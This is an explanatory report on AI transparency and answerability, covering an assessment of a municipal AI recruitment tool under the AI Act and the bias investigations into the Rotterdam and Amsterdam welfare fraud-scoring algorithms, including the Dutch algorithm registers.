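Under the AI Act, the company that makes the tool is the provider and the municipality is the deployer. They share responsibility for how the tool behaves because they jointly write an interview template based on the requirement profile. The template sets the questions, the scoring methods and the weight of each answer. An applicant who finds the questions unfair might therefore have to complain to both organisations.

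### When a question counts as settled

Brännström and colleagues borrow their account of questions from inquisitive semantics, a branch of logic that defines a question by the information that would resolve it. They represent a question as a set of alternative networks, one for each possible answer. Let *L*(*N*) be the set of all networks that someone could get by adding detail to a network *N*, including *N* itself. If the alternatives are *N*₁ to *N*ₖ, a system with network *P* settles the question when

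*L*(*P*) ⊆ *L*(*N*ᵢ) for exactly one *i*.

In other words, the system fits one answer and rules out the others, and no further detail could change this.

For example, an applicant might ask whether the tool uses her CV for scoring. If it did, its network would have a path from the CV to the score. There is no such path, so the answer is no. A question is structurally answerable when the network alone is enough to settle it, as it is here. The answer is only as reliable as the network, and the researchers relied on the developers' word that the tool excludes CVs.

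If she asks whether a machine scored her answers, she can't find out from the network, because it shows three automated routes and one human route from answers to scores but not which one her answers took. That requires a trace, a record of one particular run. The diagram shows even less about how the tool scores free-text answers, because that step is a single arrow with no further detail. The researchers say this could be a gap in their diagram, but a more detailed one might not add much if the step is an opaque model.

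A question can also rest on a false assumption. An applicant who asks "What did the selection meeting think of me?" can't get an answer if the municipality has abolished the meeting.

### Three ways to install the same tool

Neither organisation's network contains both the applicant's chat answers and the hiring manager's final choice. Her original question therefore needs what the researchers call compositional answerability, which depends on how the organisations join the two networks. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026), by the same researchers, argues that the legal division between provider and deployer can itself create black boxes, because it hides how the system, its users and the people affected are related.

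They compared three ways in which the municipality could use the tool:

- **Intake:** the tool collects applications and removes people who lack a hard requirement. Staff assess everyone else as before.
- **Scoring:** the tool's scores replace those of the recruiter and the hiring manager. They still meet to choose a shortlist, but they start from its ranking.
- **Cut-off:** the municipality drops the meeting. Candidates above a certain rank go on to the personality test and the interview, and the rest are out.

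If the tool only handles intake, candidates who meet the hard requirements can't lose the job because of a low chat score. When it also scores candidates, the recruiter and the manager arrive at the meeting without having formed their own opinions. They can accept the ranking without effort, but to overrule it they have to read each candidate's full record. People in the apartment experiments had a similar problem when they used the model's price as their starting point.

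With a cut-off, no one at the municipality considers the lower-ranked candidates. Brännström and colleagues say that AI judgement alone excludes these candidates. This is a slight overstatement, because the provider's human evaluators may have scored some of them.

The software is identical in all three arrangements, so testing it alone would give the same result each time and could not show whether a low score ends an application or has no effect on it. Selbst and colleagues use the term "framing trap" for the mistake of checking one component and assuming that the finding holds for the whole process.

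### One question, three people

An answer can exist somewhere in the process without reaching the person who needs it. Role-dependent answerability accounts for this. For each role, the researchers list the questions people need answered, what those people know about how the process works, and which values they can look up. A recruiter may know that the tool scores every answer a candidate gives (knowledge of the process) without being able to see a particular candidate's scores (access to values).

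The tool collects the applicant's chat answers first and then scores each one separately, but the only result she sees is her total score. She will probably imagine an AI interviewer that followed the conversation and formed an impression of her. Brännström and colleagues compare this to the Eliza effect, named after a 1960s chatbot that people credited with understanding. She may therefore ask which remark spoiled the interview, although in automated scoring a bad answer to one question can't affect the score for another.

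The recruiter sees the total and a score for each question. Human evaluators scored some of the candidates, but nothing on her screen shows which ones, so she could reasonably assume that software produced every score. The evaluators take earlier answers into account when they score later ones, so two candidates with the same score may have got it in different ways. If the recruiter tells an applicant that "the system" marked them down on leadership, she may be wrong, because a human evaluator may have done it.

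If the applicant appeals, an auditor, whom the researchers call the appeals assessor, can read every question, answer and score, and knows how the tool works. In their example, the candidate gave hostile answers to questions 3 and 4, which scored zero. Her answers to questions 5 to 20 were very competent but all got low scores. The zeros are easy to explain. The low scores make no sense if software marked each answer separately, though they might if a human evaluator was still annoyed about questions 3 and 4. The auditor can't find out whether software or a person scored the answers, because the provider keeps that information and it doesn't appear in the records that reach the municipality.

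The researchers apply a cautious rule to partial views like the auditor's. Someone who sees six inputs to a result cannot conclude that those six produced it if a hidden seventh might have overridden them.

They judged 24 questions in total, for five roles. These four bear on the applicant's rejection:

| Who asks | Question | Before the tool | Intake | Scoring | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
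| Applicant | How did the criteria affect my outcome? | Yes, through others | Yes, through others | Partly, through others | Partly, through others |
| Recruiter | Does this candidate meet the criteria? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly above the cut-off, no below it |
| Auditor | What was the decision based on? | Yes, through others | Yes, through others | Partly | Partly |
| Auditor | Did staff follow the official procedure? | No | No | Partly | Partly |

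"Through others" means that the person has to rely on somebody who has access. Before the municipality starts using the tool, for example, the applicant can find out how the criteria affected her only if the people who assessed her tell her.

### What the assessment found

Much of the information people couldn't get was unrelated to AI. In the municipality's existing process, 8 of the 24 questions had no complete answer because staff recorded their meetings and informal decisions only in personal notes and rough scores. Using the tool for intake would not have changed any of the 24 verdicts.

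Using the tool for scoring would have made 13 questions harder to answer. For instance, the HR manager could trace personal data through the old process, but could not do so when the process included the provider's outsourced evaluators. At least two questions would have become easier, including whether staff had followed the official procedure. This is presumably because the tool keeps answers and scores that an auditor can check, while the old selection meeting left hardly any record.

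In response to the findings, the municipality introduced new routines for recording informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates human evaluators had scored. Neither change required explaining a neural network, and each helps with several questions.

The provider also offered few ways to explore the results. Staff could not easily search the answers, change an assessment or rerun the scoring with a different answer. Rerunning it would be especially useful to the applicant. Because the software scores answers separately, the municipality could replace one of her answers and see how much her total changed. This would give her a counterfactual explanation from the scoring system itself, like the one about the arrear in the credit example.

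The verdicts are the researchers' own judgements, and another team might draw the line between "partly" and "no" elsewhere. The municipality and the provider were keen to comply with the AI Act, which made a more thorough study possible. A less cooperative provider might never have mentioned the human evaluators, and the diagram would have shown three routes to a score instead of four.

### Why the researchers set understanding aside

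Brännström and colleagues think it matters whether the person who receives an answer understands it, but they give two reasons for leaving this question out.

One good reason to check answerability first is that the information has to exist before anyone can explain it. If nobody recorded why the meeting dropped a candidate, a letter giving the reasons would be guesswork, however clear and friendly it was.

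The other reason is that people's questions come from their own rights and duties, so the answers should already be relevant and fairly easy for them to grasp. This reason is less convincing, because the expert in the Austrian case also started from what CK needed to know, yet recommended giving her a formula that most people could not have used. Brännström and colleagues concede that relevance doesn't guarantee understanding, and they consider the recipient's understanding an important part of what their theory still has to cover.

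Leaving it out makes the difference between the two properties easy to see. From a diagram and a list of who has access to what, an auditor can establish what applicants can find out, without speaking to any of them. Finding out whether applicants would understand the answer takes an experiment, like those with heatmaps and price models. The remedies also differ. Labelling the candidates whom humans scored makes the process more transparent to recruiters immediately, even if some recruiters misread the label.

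The separation is not quite complete, however, because the researchers' definition of a role still involves some understanding. A role includes the parts of the process that a person knows about and can interpret, and training is one source of this knowledge. By this definition, a recruiter who never learned that the software scores each answer separately would lack some answers, even with the full record on her screen.

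### Whether the wider concept can be checked

Once transparency covers data, contracts, meetings and staff, critics can object that it has become too broad to check. Any organisation will have disclosed some things and not others, so both it and its opponents can find evidence for their claims.

In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) discuss AI in public services, such as systems that issue parking fines. They accept that "transparency" has no exact definition, only a family of related uses. They propose asking whether the organisation can produce each particular transparency measure, whether it relates to people's lived experience, and whether people can act on it, rather than rating a whole system. The answers depend on who is asking. For example, many individuals find a freedom of information request baffling, but it can be very useful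 to a committed citizens' group.

A label saying that a human scored the applicant's answers does well on this test. The provider can produce it easily, and it corrects her mistaken idea of what happened in the interview. She can act on it only if the municipality has an appeals process. The test is more demanding than checking whether a document exists, and much more specific than asking whether the municipality is "transparent".

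Murray-Rust and colleagues count legal obstacles and a lack of skills or resources among the things that can make a measure impossible. The municipality could not have produced the reasons for its shortlists, because nobody wrote them down. That was a fault in the process, and an assessor who asked what the municipality could produce and recorded only "not producible" would be excusing it.

Another approach is to divide transparency into kinds. Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues (2024) studied AI systems that collect knowledge within companies, for example by identifying which employees are experts on a subject. *Through the Looking-Glass* distinguishes transparency about a system's inner workings, its operation in the organisation, and the long-term effects of its use. For the recruitment tool, an assessor could ask how it scores an answer, who sees the score, and whether the municipality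 hires different people after a few years of using it. Each question needs different evidence. The assessment by Brännström and colleagues could not cover long-term effects because the municipality had not yet started using the tool.

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about what people can check for themselves. They surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers about 13 features, ranging from source citations to independent audits. Only 28 per cent of the users said that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53 per cent of the builders and 49 per cent of the policymakers.

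Of the 400 respondents, 121 could not say whether independent audits were available for an AI tool they used. For features people see while using a tool, such as citations, between 10 and 35 could not say. This partly supports the critics. Anyone can see whether a chatbot cites its sources, but most people have no easy way to know whether the company has been audited. Ordinary users are therefore the wrong people to rely on for checking this, though others may still be able to.

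The survey also shows that general support for transparency reveals little about people's priorities, since every group rated every feature about 4 or higher out of 5 on average. When users had to choose the three most useful features for a health question, 74 per cent chose sources and only 4 per cent chose independent audits. Priorities also changed with the task. When builders had to choose between AI models instead of judging a single answer, the share who picked at least one feature concerning how companies govern their systems rose from 56 to 77 per cent. A municipality deciding whether to buy a tool is in much the same position as these builders, so it has good reason to ask about the process around the model even if most applicants never would.

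Smith and colleagues conclude that no single standard can serve everyone. Answerability fits this conclusion because each role gets its own list of questions. "Is the hiring process transparent?" is too broad to check, but an auditor can find out in an afternoon whether the records show who scored a particular candidate. Someone still has to choose the level of detail. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2025) applies the same kind of diagram to an outsourced hiring process. It notes that the diagrams can be very detailed or very abstract, and uses three levels of detail for that case.

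The lists of questions are a weaker point. Brännström and colleagues say their method cannot determine which questions are legitimate, and that many organisations struggle to say what they owe to whom. An organisation could therefore do well by leaving out awkward questions. In the municipal study, the researchers used staff members' professional responsibilities to judge what people in each role need to know. They mention no applicants among their interviewees, though a rejected applicant might well want to ask whether the manager had already promised the job to someone else.

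She would get the wrong answer from the diagram. Brännström and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who lets friends through more easily. In the diagram, these friends seem to have passed the selection meeting like everybody else, but they actually took a route that isn't shown. Once someone suspects favouritism, the researchers can add that route as an alternative and look for evidence of it. The municipality's new records may help if the manager writes down the real reason for each decision.

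## Welfare fraud scoring in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

In the hiring study, the municipality let outsiders examine its process before it started using the tool. Dutch parents who claimed childcare benefit had no such protection. The government used an algorithm to create risk profiles of them, and they could not find out why the authorities had picked them. Over six years, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

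Meanwhile, Dutch cities were developing their own algorithms to choose which people on welfare to check. Rotterdam and Amsterdam both eventually let reporters examine theirs.

### Rotterdam's 500 trees

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. In 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an analysis of the model. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the method they used.

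The model used 315 inputs about each person, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' opinions. It ran them through 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each. The training algorithm built the trees one after another, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. Every tree produced a number, and the model combined these into a risk score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score and typically investigated the top 1,000 to 1,500.

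With up to 4,500 questions, this model is about as long as the bank's large decision tree. A single route through the bank's tree was enough to explain a refusal. To reproduce a Rotterdam score, somebody would have to follow 500 routes and add up the results, and no single route would explain the score.

The reporters spent nearly two years sending requests to dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam released its model. The city first sent the training code, a list of the inputs ranked by importance, and evaluations of the model's performance. It released the model file after months of sometimes contentious negotiations. It refused to share the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. The file containing the charts also held the records of nearly 13,000 people, without their names, and Rotterdam said that "this should not have happened".

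### Changing one attribute at a time

The reporters could run the model, so they could test it without reading its decision trees. To test the effect of sex, they made two copies of the training data, listed everyone as male in one and female in the other, and scored both. The copies were otherwise identical, so any difference in the scores came from how the model treated sex. They then counted how many people in each copy scored above the cutoff for the top tenth of scores in the original data.

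About 11.3 per cent of the all-female copy landed above the line, and about 9 per cent of the all-male copy. The other main results, also from changing everyone's record, were as follows:

| Compared groups | How much likelier the first was to land above the line |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 times |
| People who had not passed the Dutch language requirement, and people who passed it 720 days earlier | More than 1.5 times |
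| People with poor Dutch on all the language inputs, and people with good Dutch | 2.22 times |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men (several attributes changed together) | More than 5 times |

Age mattered more than sex or parenthood. Changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

Comparing real groups would have given different answers. Parents in the data were over-represented above the line by a factor of almost 1.7, but changing everybody's record to that of a parent of one child gave a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap came from other characteristics common among parents, such as having been in a relationship. Women scored only 0.01 higher than men on average, but changing sex alone made a difference of almost 0.02, so women's other characteristics must have partly offset the penalty.

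Some of the invented people were improbable, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The reporters tried to limit this by changing linked inputs together, and they repeated the tests on artificial data with mostly similar results. Their "high risk" group was also broad. It included a tenth of 30,000 people, or 3,000, which was at least twice as many as the city usually investigated, although other cut-offs gave similar results.

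The model was meant to find groups with more irregularities, so a higher score for women isn't necessarily a mistake. The reporters had no record of which people in the data had broken the rules, so they couldn't check whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men. Rotterdam accepted their overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions.

The model's accuracy is also less clear than the coverage suggested. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed one of its performance graphs, called it "essentially random guessing". In internal documents, the city rated it 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. About 21 per cent of a random sample of recipients had some irregularity, so if the city's figure refers to successful checks, the model would have found one in roughly 32 of every 100 people checked. That is better than chance, but about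 two-thirds of the people called in would have been called in unnecessarily.

### What the model file left out

Anyone with the right skills could use the model file to measure how much being young raised a score, but not to tell whether the city had good grounds for treating young people as a risk. Rotterdam had trained the model on data about people it had already investigated. It had chosen some of them at random and others because of anonymous tips or checks on a whole group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had some irregularity, compared with 21 per cent in the random sample.

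This kind of selection can create a pattern where none exists. Braun and colleagues give the example of tips that uncover more irregularities than other checks and more often concern women. The model would then associate women with irregularities even if they broke the rules no more often than men. Nobody knows whether this happened in Rotterdam, but the dataset certainly underrepresented young people. It included 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of that size would have included about 880. The reporters could discover this only because they could compare the accidentally released records with public statistics.

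The caseworkers' notes, which included comments on people's appearance and attitude, raise a similar problem. People with poor Dutch were less likely to have a comment on their attitude, and for the reporters' imaginary migrant worker, the missing comment slightly raised the score. The model file is enough to measure that effect, but not to find out why a caseworker left the field blank. It is also not enough to explain the language code "0", which many recipients had and which tended to go with high scores. The city admitted that it didn't understand the code either.

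The training code contained a script for checking whether the model flagged too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status. Rotterdam confirmed, when the reporters asked, that it had not used the script, and the city's handbook for data scientists doesn't mention it. The code was misleading in this respect, because a reader would naturally assume that somebody had run the check.

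The model did not determine what happened to people after a high score. According to Braun and colleagues, some people only had to hand in documents, while others received home visits from investigators who reportedly went through their laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to cuts or large repayment demands. The city describes the process very differently in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the city council. It calls the re-examination a periodic interview that is the same for everybody, however the city selected them. It says that fraud investigations are separate, start from a concrete report or signal, and have never used an algorithm.

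Both accounts may be largely true. A committee of experts and interested parties considered the case on behalf of the organisation Algorithm Audit. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) gives the committee's advice. The committee agrees that a re-examination is not formally a fraud investigation, but says that it can work like one in practice and that people find the invitation stressful.

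### Who found the problem first

Rotterdam put the model on hold in mid-2021, although the Pulitzer Center story credits the 2023 investigation with forcing the suspension. Newspapers had reported the findings of the city's own court of audit in April 2021. In *gekleurde technologie*, the court, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned that low literacy could act as a proxy for other characteristics and bias the results, and that citizens could not clearly see what part the algorithm played in their invitation. The auditors had identified a central risk two years before the reporters published their measurements of it.

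The reporters' work still helped other experts, because it made enough details public for the Algorithm Audit committee to judge which inputs a city might fairly use. The committee accepted missed appointments and age. It rejected postcode, sex, visits to a psychologist, "assertiveness" and "professional appearance". It also concluded that a city must be able to explain how it selects people, and that Rotterdam's training method was too complex for this. This conclusion seems right for a resident who wants to know why the city chose her, even though specialists learned a great deal about the same model.

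### Amsterdam's simpler model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. The model screened new applications for welfare and flagged those that seemed to need investigation, a job caseworkers had done before. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases.

Smart Check had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not sex, nationality or age. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Its developers can draw each contribution as a curve, much like the graphs in the bike rental experiment, so a person can see how having more assets changes the score without following hundreds of decision trees.

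When the reporters asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city complied immediately. It could not legally share applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests, the city ran them, and the reporters received the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* suggests this arrangement could be a template for checking other public algorithms. The arrangement requires some trust, because the city could have sent false numbers. The reporters saw no sign of that, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

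Amsterdam also consulted the people it planned to score. In autumn 2021 it presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. After hearing the council's comments, the city reduced the number of inputs and dropped age. But the council still opposed the plan after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it asked the city to stop. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that the algorithm was out of proportion to the problem. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that they had wanted to know "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" They couldn't learn this from the curves, because it depended on how often the model would be wrong about people like her and what investigators would then do.

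Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed and said there was "too much emotion" in the group. But the council objected to scoring people this way, not because it misunderstood the model, and a recipient could have understood every curve and still shared that objection.

### Bias before and during the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were mistaken. Which group had the higher error rate depends on how one counts mistakes. According to Lighthouse's figures, this first model flagged 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. A non-Dutch applicant was therefore more likely to face a pointless investigation, but a flag was more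 likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch (40 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for non-Dutch applicants).

Amsterdam chose the first measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. To close the gap, it changed how much each past case counted in training. The city gave cases that had deserved investigation more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less weight otherwise. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. This worked on the test applications, but the gap on the second measure grew.

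In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias came back in the opposite direction:

| Who or what chose the cases | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men, non-Dutch and especially non-Western nationals |
| Adjusted model, on test applications | Men, with little difference left by nationality |
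| Adjusted model, in the pilot | Women, Dutch nationals |

In the pilot, the model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people for investigation than before and was no better than caseworkers at identifying whom to investigate.

Everybody involved could inspect the adjusted model before the pilot, but this did not help them foresee the problems. Its curves show how the model scores an application, but not who will apply next summer or which flags will prove wrong. According to Lighthouse, there were extra investigations probably because the city had set the threshold for a flag too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Lighthouse has no such simple explanation for the reversal, though part of it may have been chance because there were so few applications.

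### Why Amsterdam stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". De Koning conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate, but he and others wanted another year or so to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

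Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought more time would not have helped. He had warned that adjusting the training data for nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women or migrant women in certain postcodes, where bias is harder to detect. He also thought it was illegitimate to judge people's future behaviour from past data. His warning has some support from Lighthouse's finding that the adjustment made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

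Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. The city knew this only because it had measured the bias in their decisions to compare it with the model's. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Caseworkers can give reasons that an applicant understands, but nobody can rerun their decisions with one attribute changed.

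### What a register would have told a resident

The Dutch government's response to such cases is a public algorithm register, a website where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. In Busuioc and colleagues' terms, these descriptions are communication rather than disclosure because the public bodies write them themselves.

For almost the whole time that Rotterdam used its model, the public could find no register entry for it. The court of audit noted in 2021 that the city lacked a complete register. By March 2022 Rotterdam had put its first entries online, including one for this model, which it had stopped using. In Leijten and Bruins Slot (2022), a written exchange between a member of parliament and the interior minister, the minister explained that public bodies generally did not have to warn people before investigating them. If an algorithm led to the investigation, however, officials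 had to tell the person so during it and explain how the algorithm worked, which would have mattered far more to a resident than an online entry.

The Algorithm Register's current entry, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, describes the ranking in plain language and makes clear that an employee, not the model, decides whether someone's benefit is lawful. It doesn't list the inputs or report any measured effects. Its machine-translated English version also states that the algorithm did not process information such as age or health. But the city's own evaluations ranked age as by far the most important input, and the inputs that the Algorithm Audit committee reviewed included ADHD.

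Amsterdam registered Smart Check around the start of the pilot. An applicant could have learned from the Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model would screen every application, what kinds of data it used, and that staff would check its flags, but not whether it had flagged her. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer than current practice and better than staff at choosing cases. It doesn't mention the pilot's results, so a reader could reasonably wonder why the city stopped using the model.

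Few residents seem likely to read either entry. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study for the interior ministry, interviewed 50 people about the national register in 43 conversations, only 4 of them with ordinary citizens. Most respondents found the site clear and reliable, but many could not find the list of algorithms without the researcher's help. A search for "parkeren" (parking) returned nothing, while "parkeer" worked. Respondents also complained of empty fields. Some noted that people with a problem often know which organisation is involved but not the name of its algorithm.

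Oversight authorities and watchdog groups don't currently find the registers useful either, according to Nieuwenhuizen's *Algorithm Registers* (2025), for which she interviewed 27 people from these organisations and from public bodies. She found that public bodies disclose selectively, but thought that having to register an algorithm may make them more careful. Similarly, staff at the Dutch consumer and market regulator told NL Digital Government that registration had given them a clearer picture of which algorithms they used.

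Open State (2024) calculated that after two years the register contained only 2 per cent of the government algorithms estimated to have a significant impact. The register grew from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 by September, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In that letter, the state secretary rejected a legal duty to register for the time being, although the data protection authority had called for one in July.

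The public has learned much more about both models from reporters and auditors than from the register. Reporters and auditors were the critical audience that Kemper and Kolkman consider necessary, but they needed time, specialist skills and cooperative officials. Officials still do not cooperate reliably. When Bits of Freedom (2025) used the freedom of information law to request the ten largest Dutch municipalities' impact assessments for their algorithms, eight missed the legal deadline.

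Even the best outside investigation does not explain why the model selected a particular resident. A woman Rotterdam called in during 2020 can now read that the model gave women higher scores, but not whether she was selected because of her sex. An expert could find out by running the model on her record and changing one entry at a time, but she would need all 315 entries as they stood that year, and the city would first have to tell her that the model had selected her.
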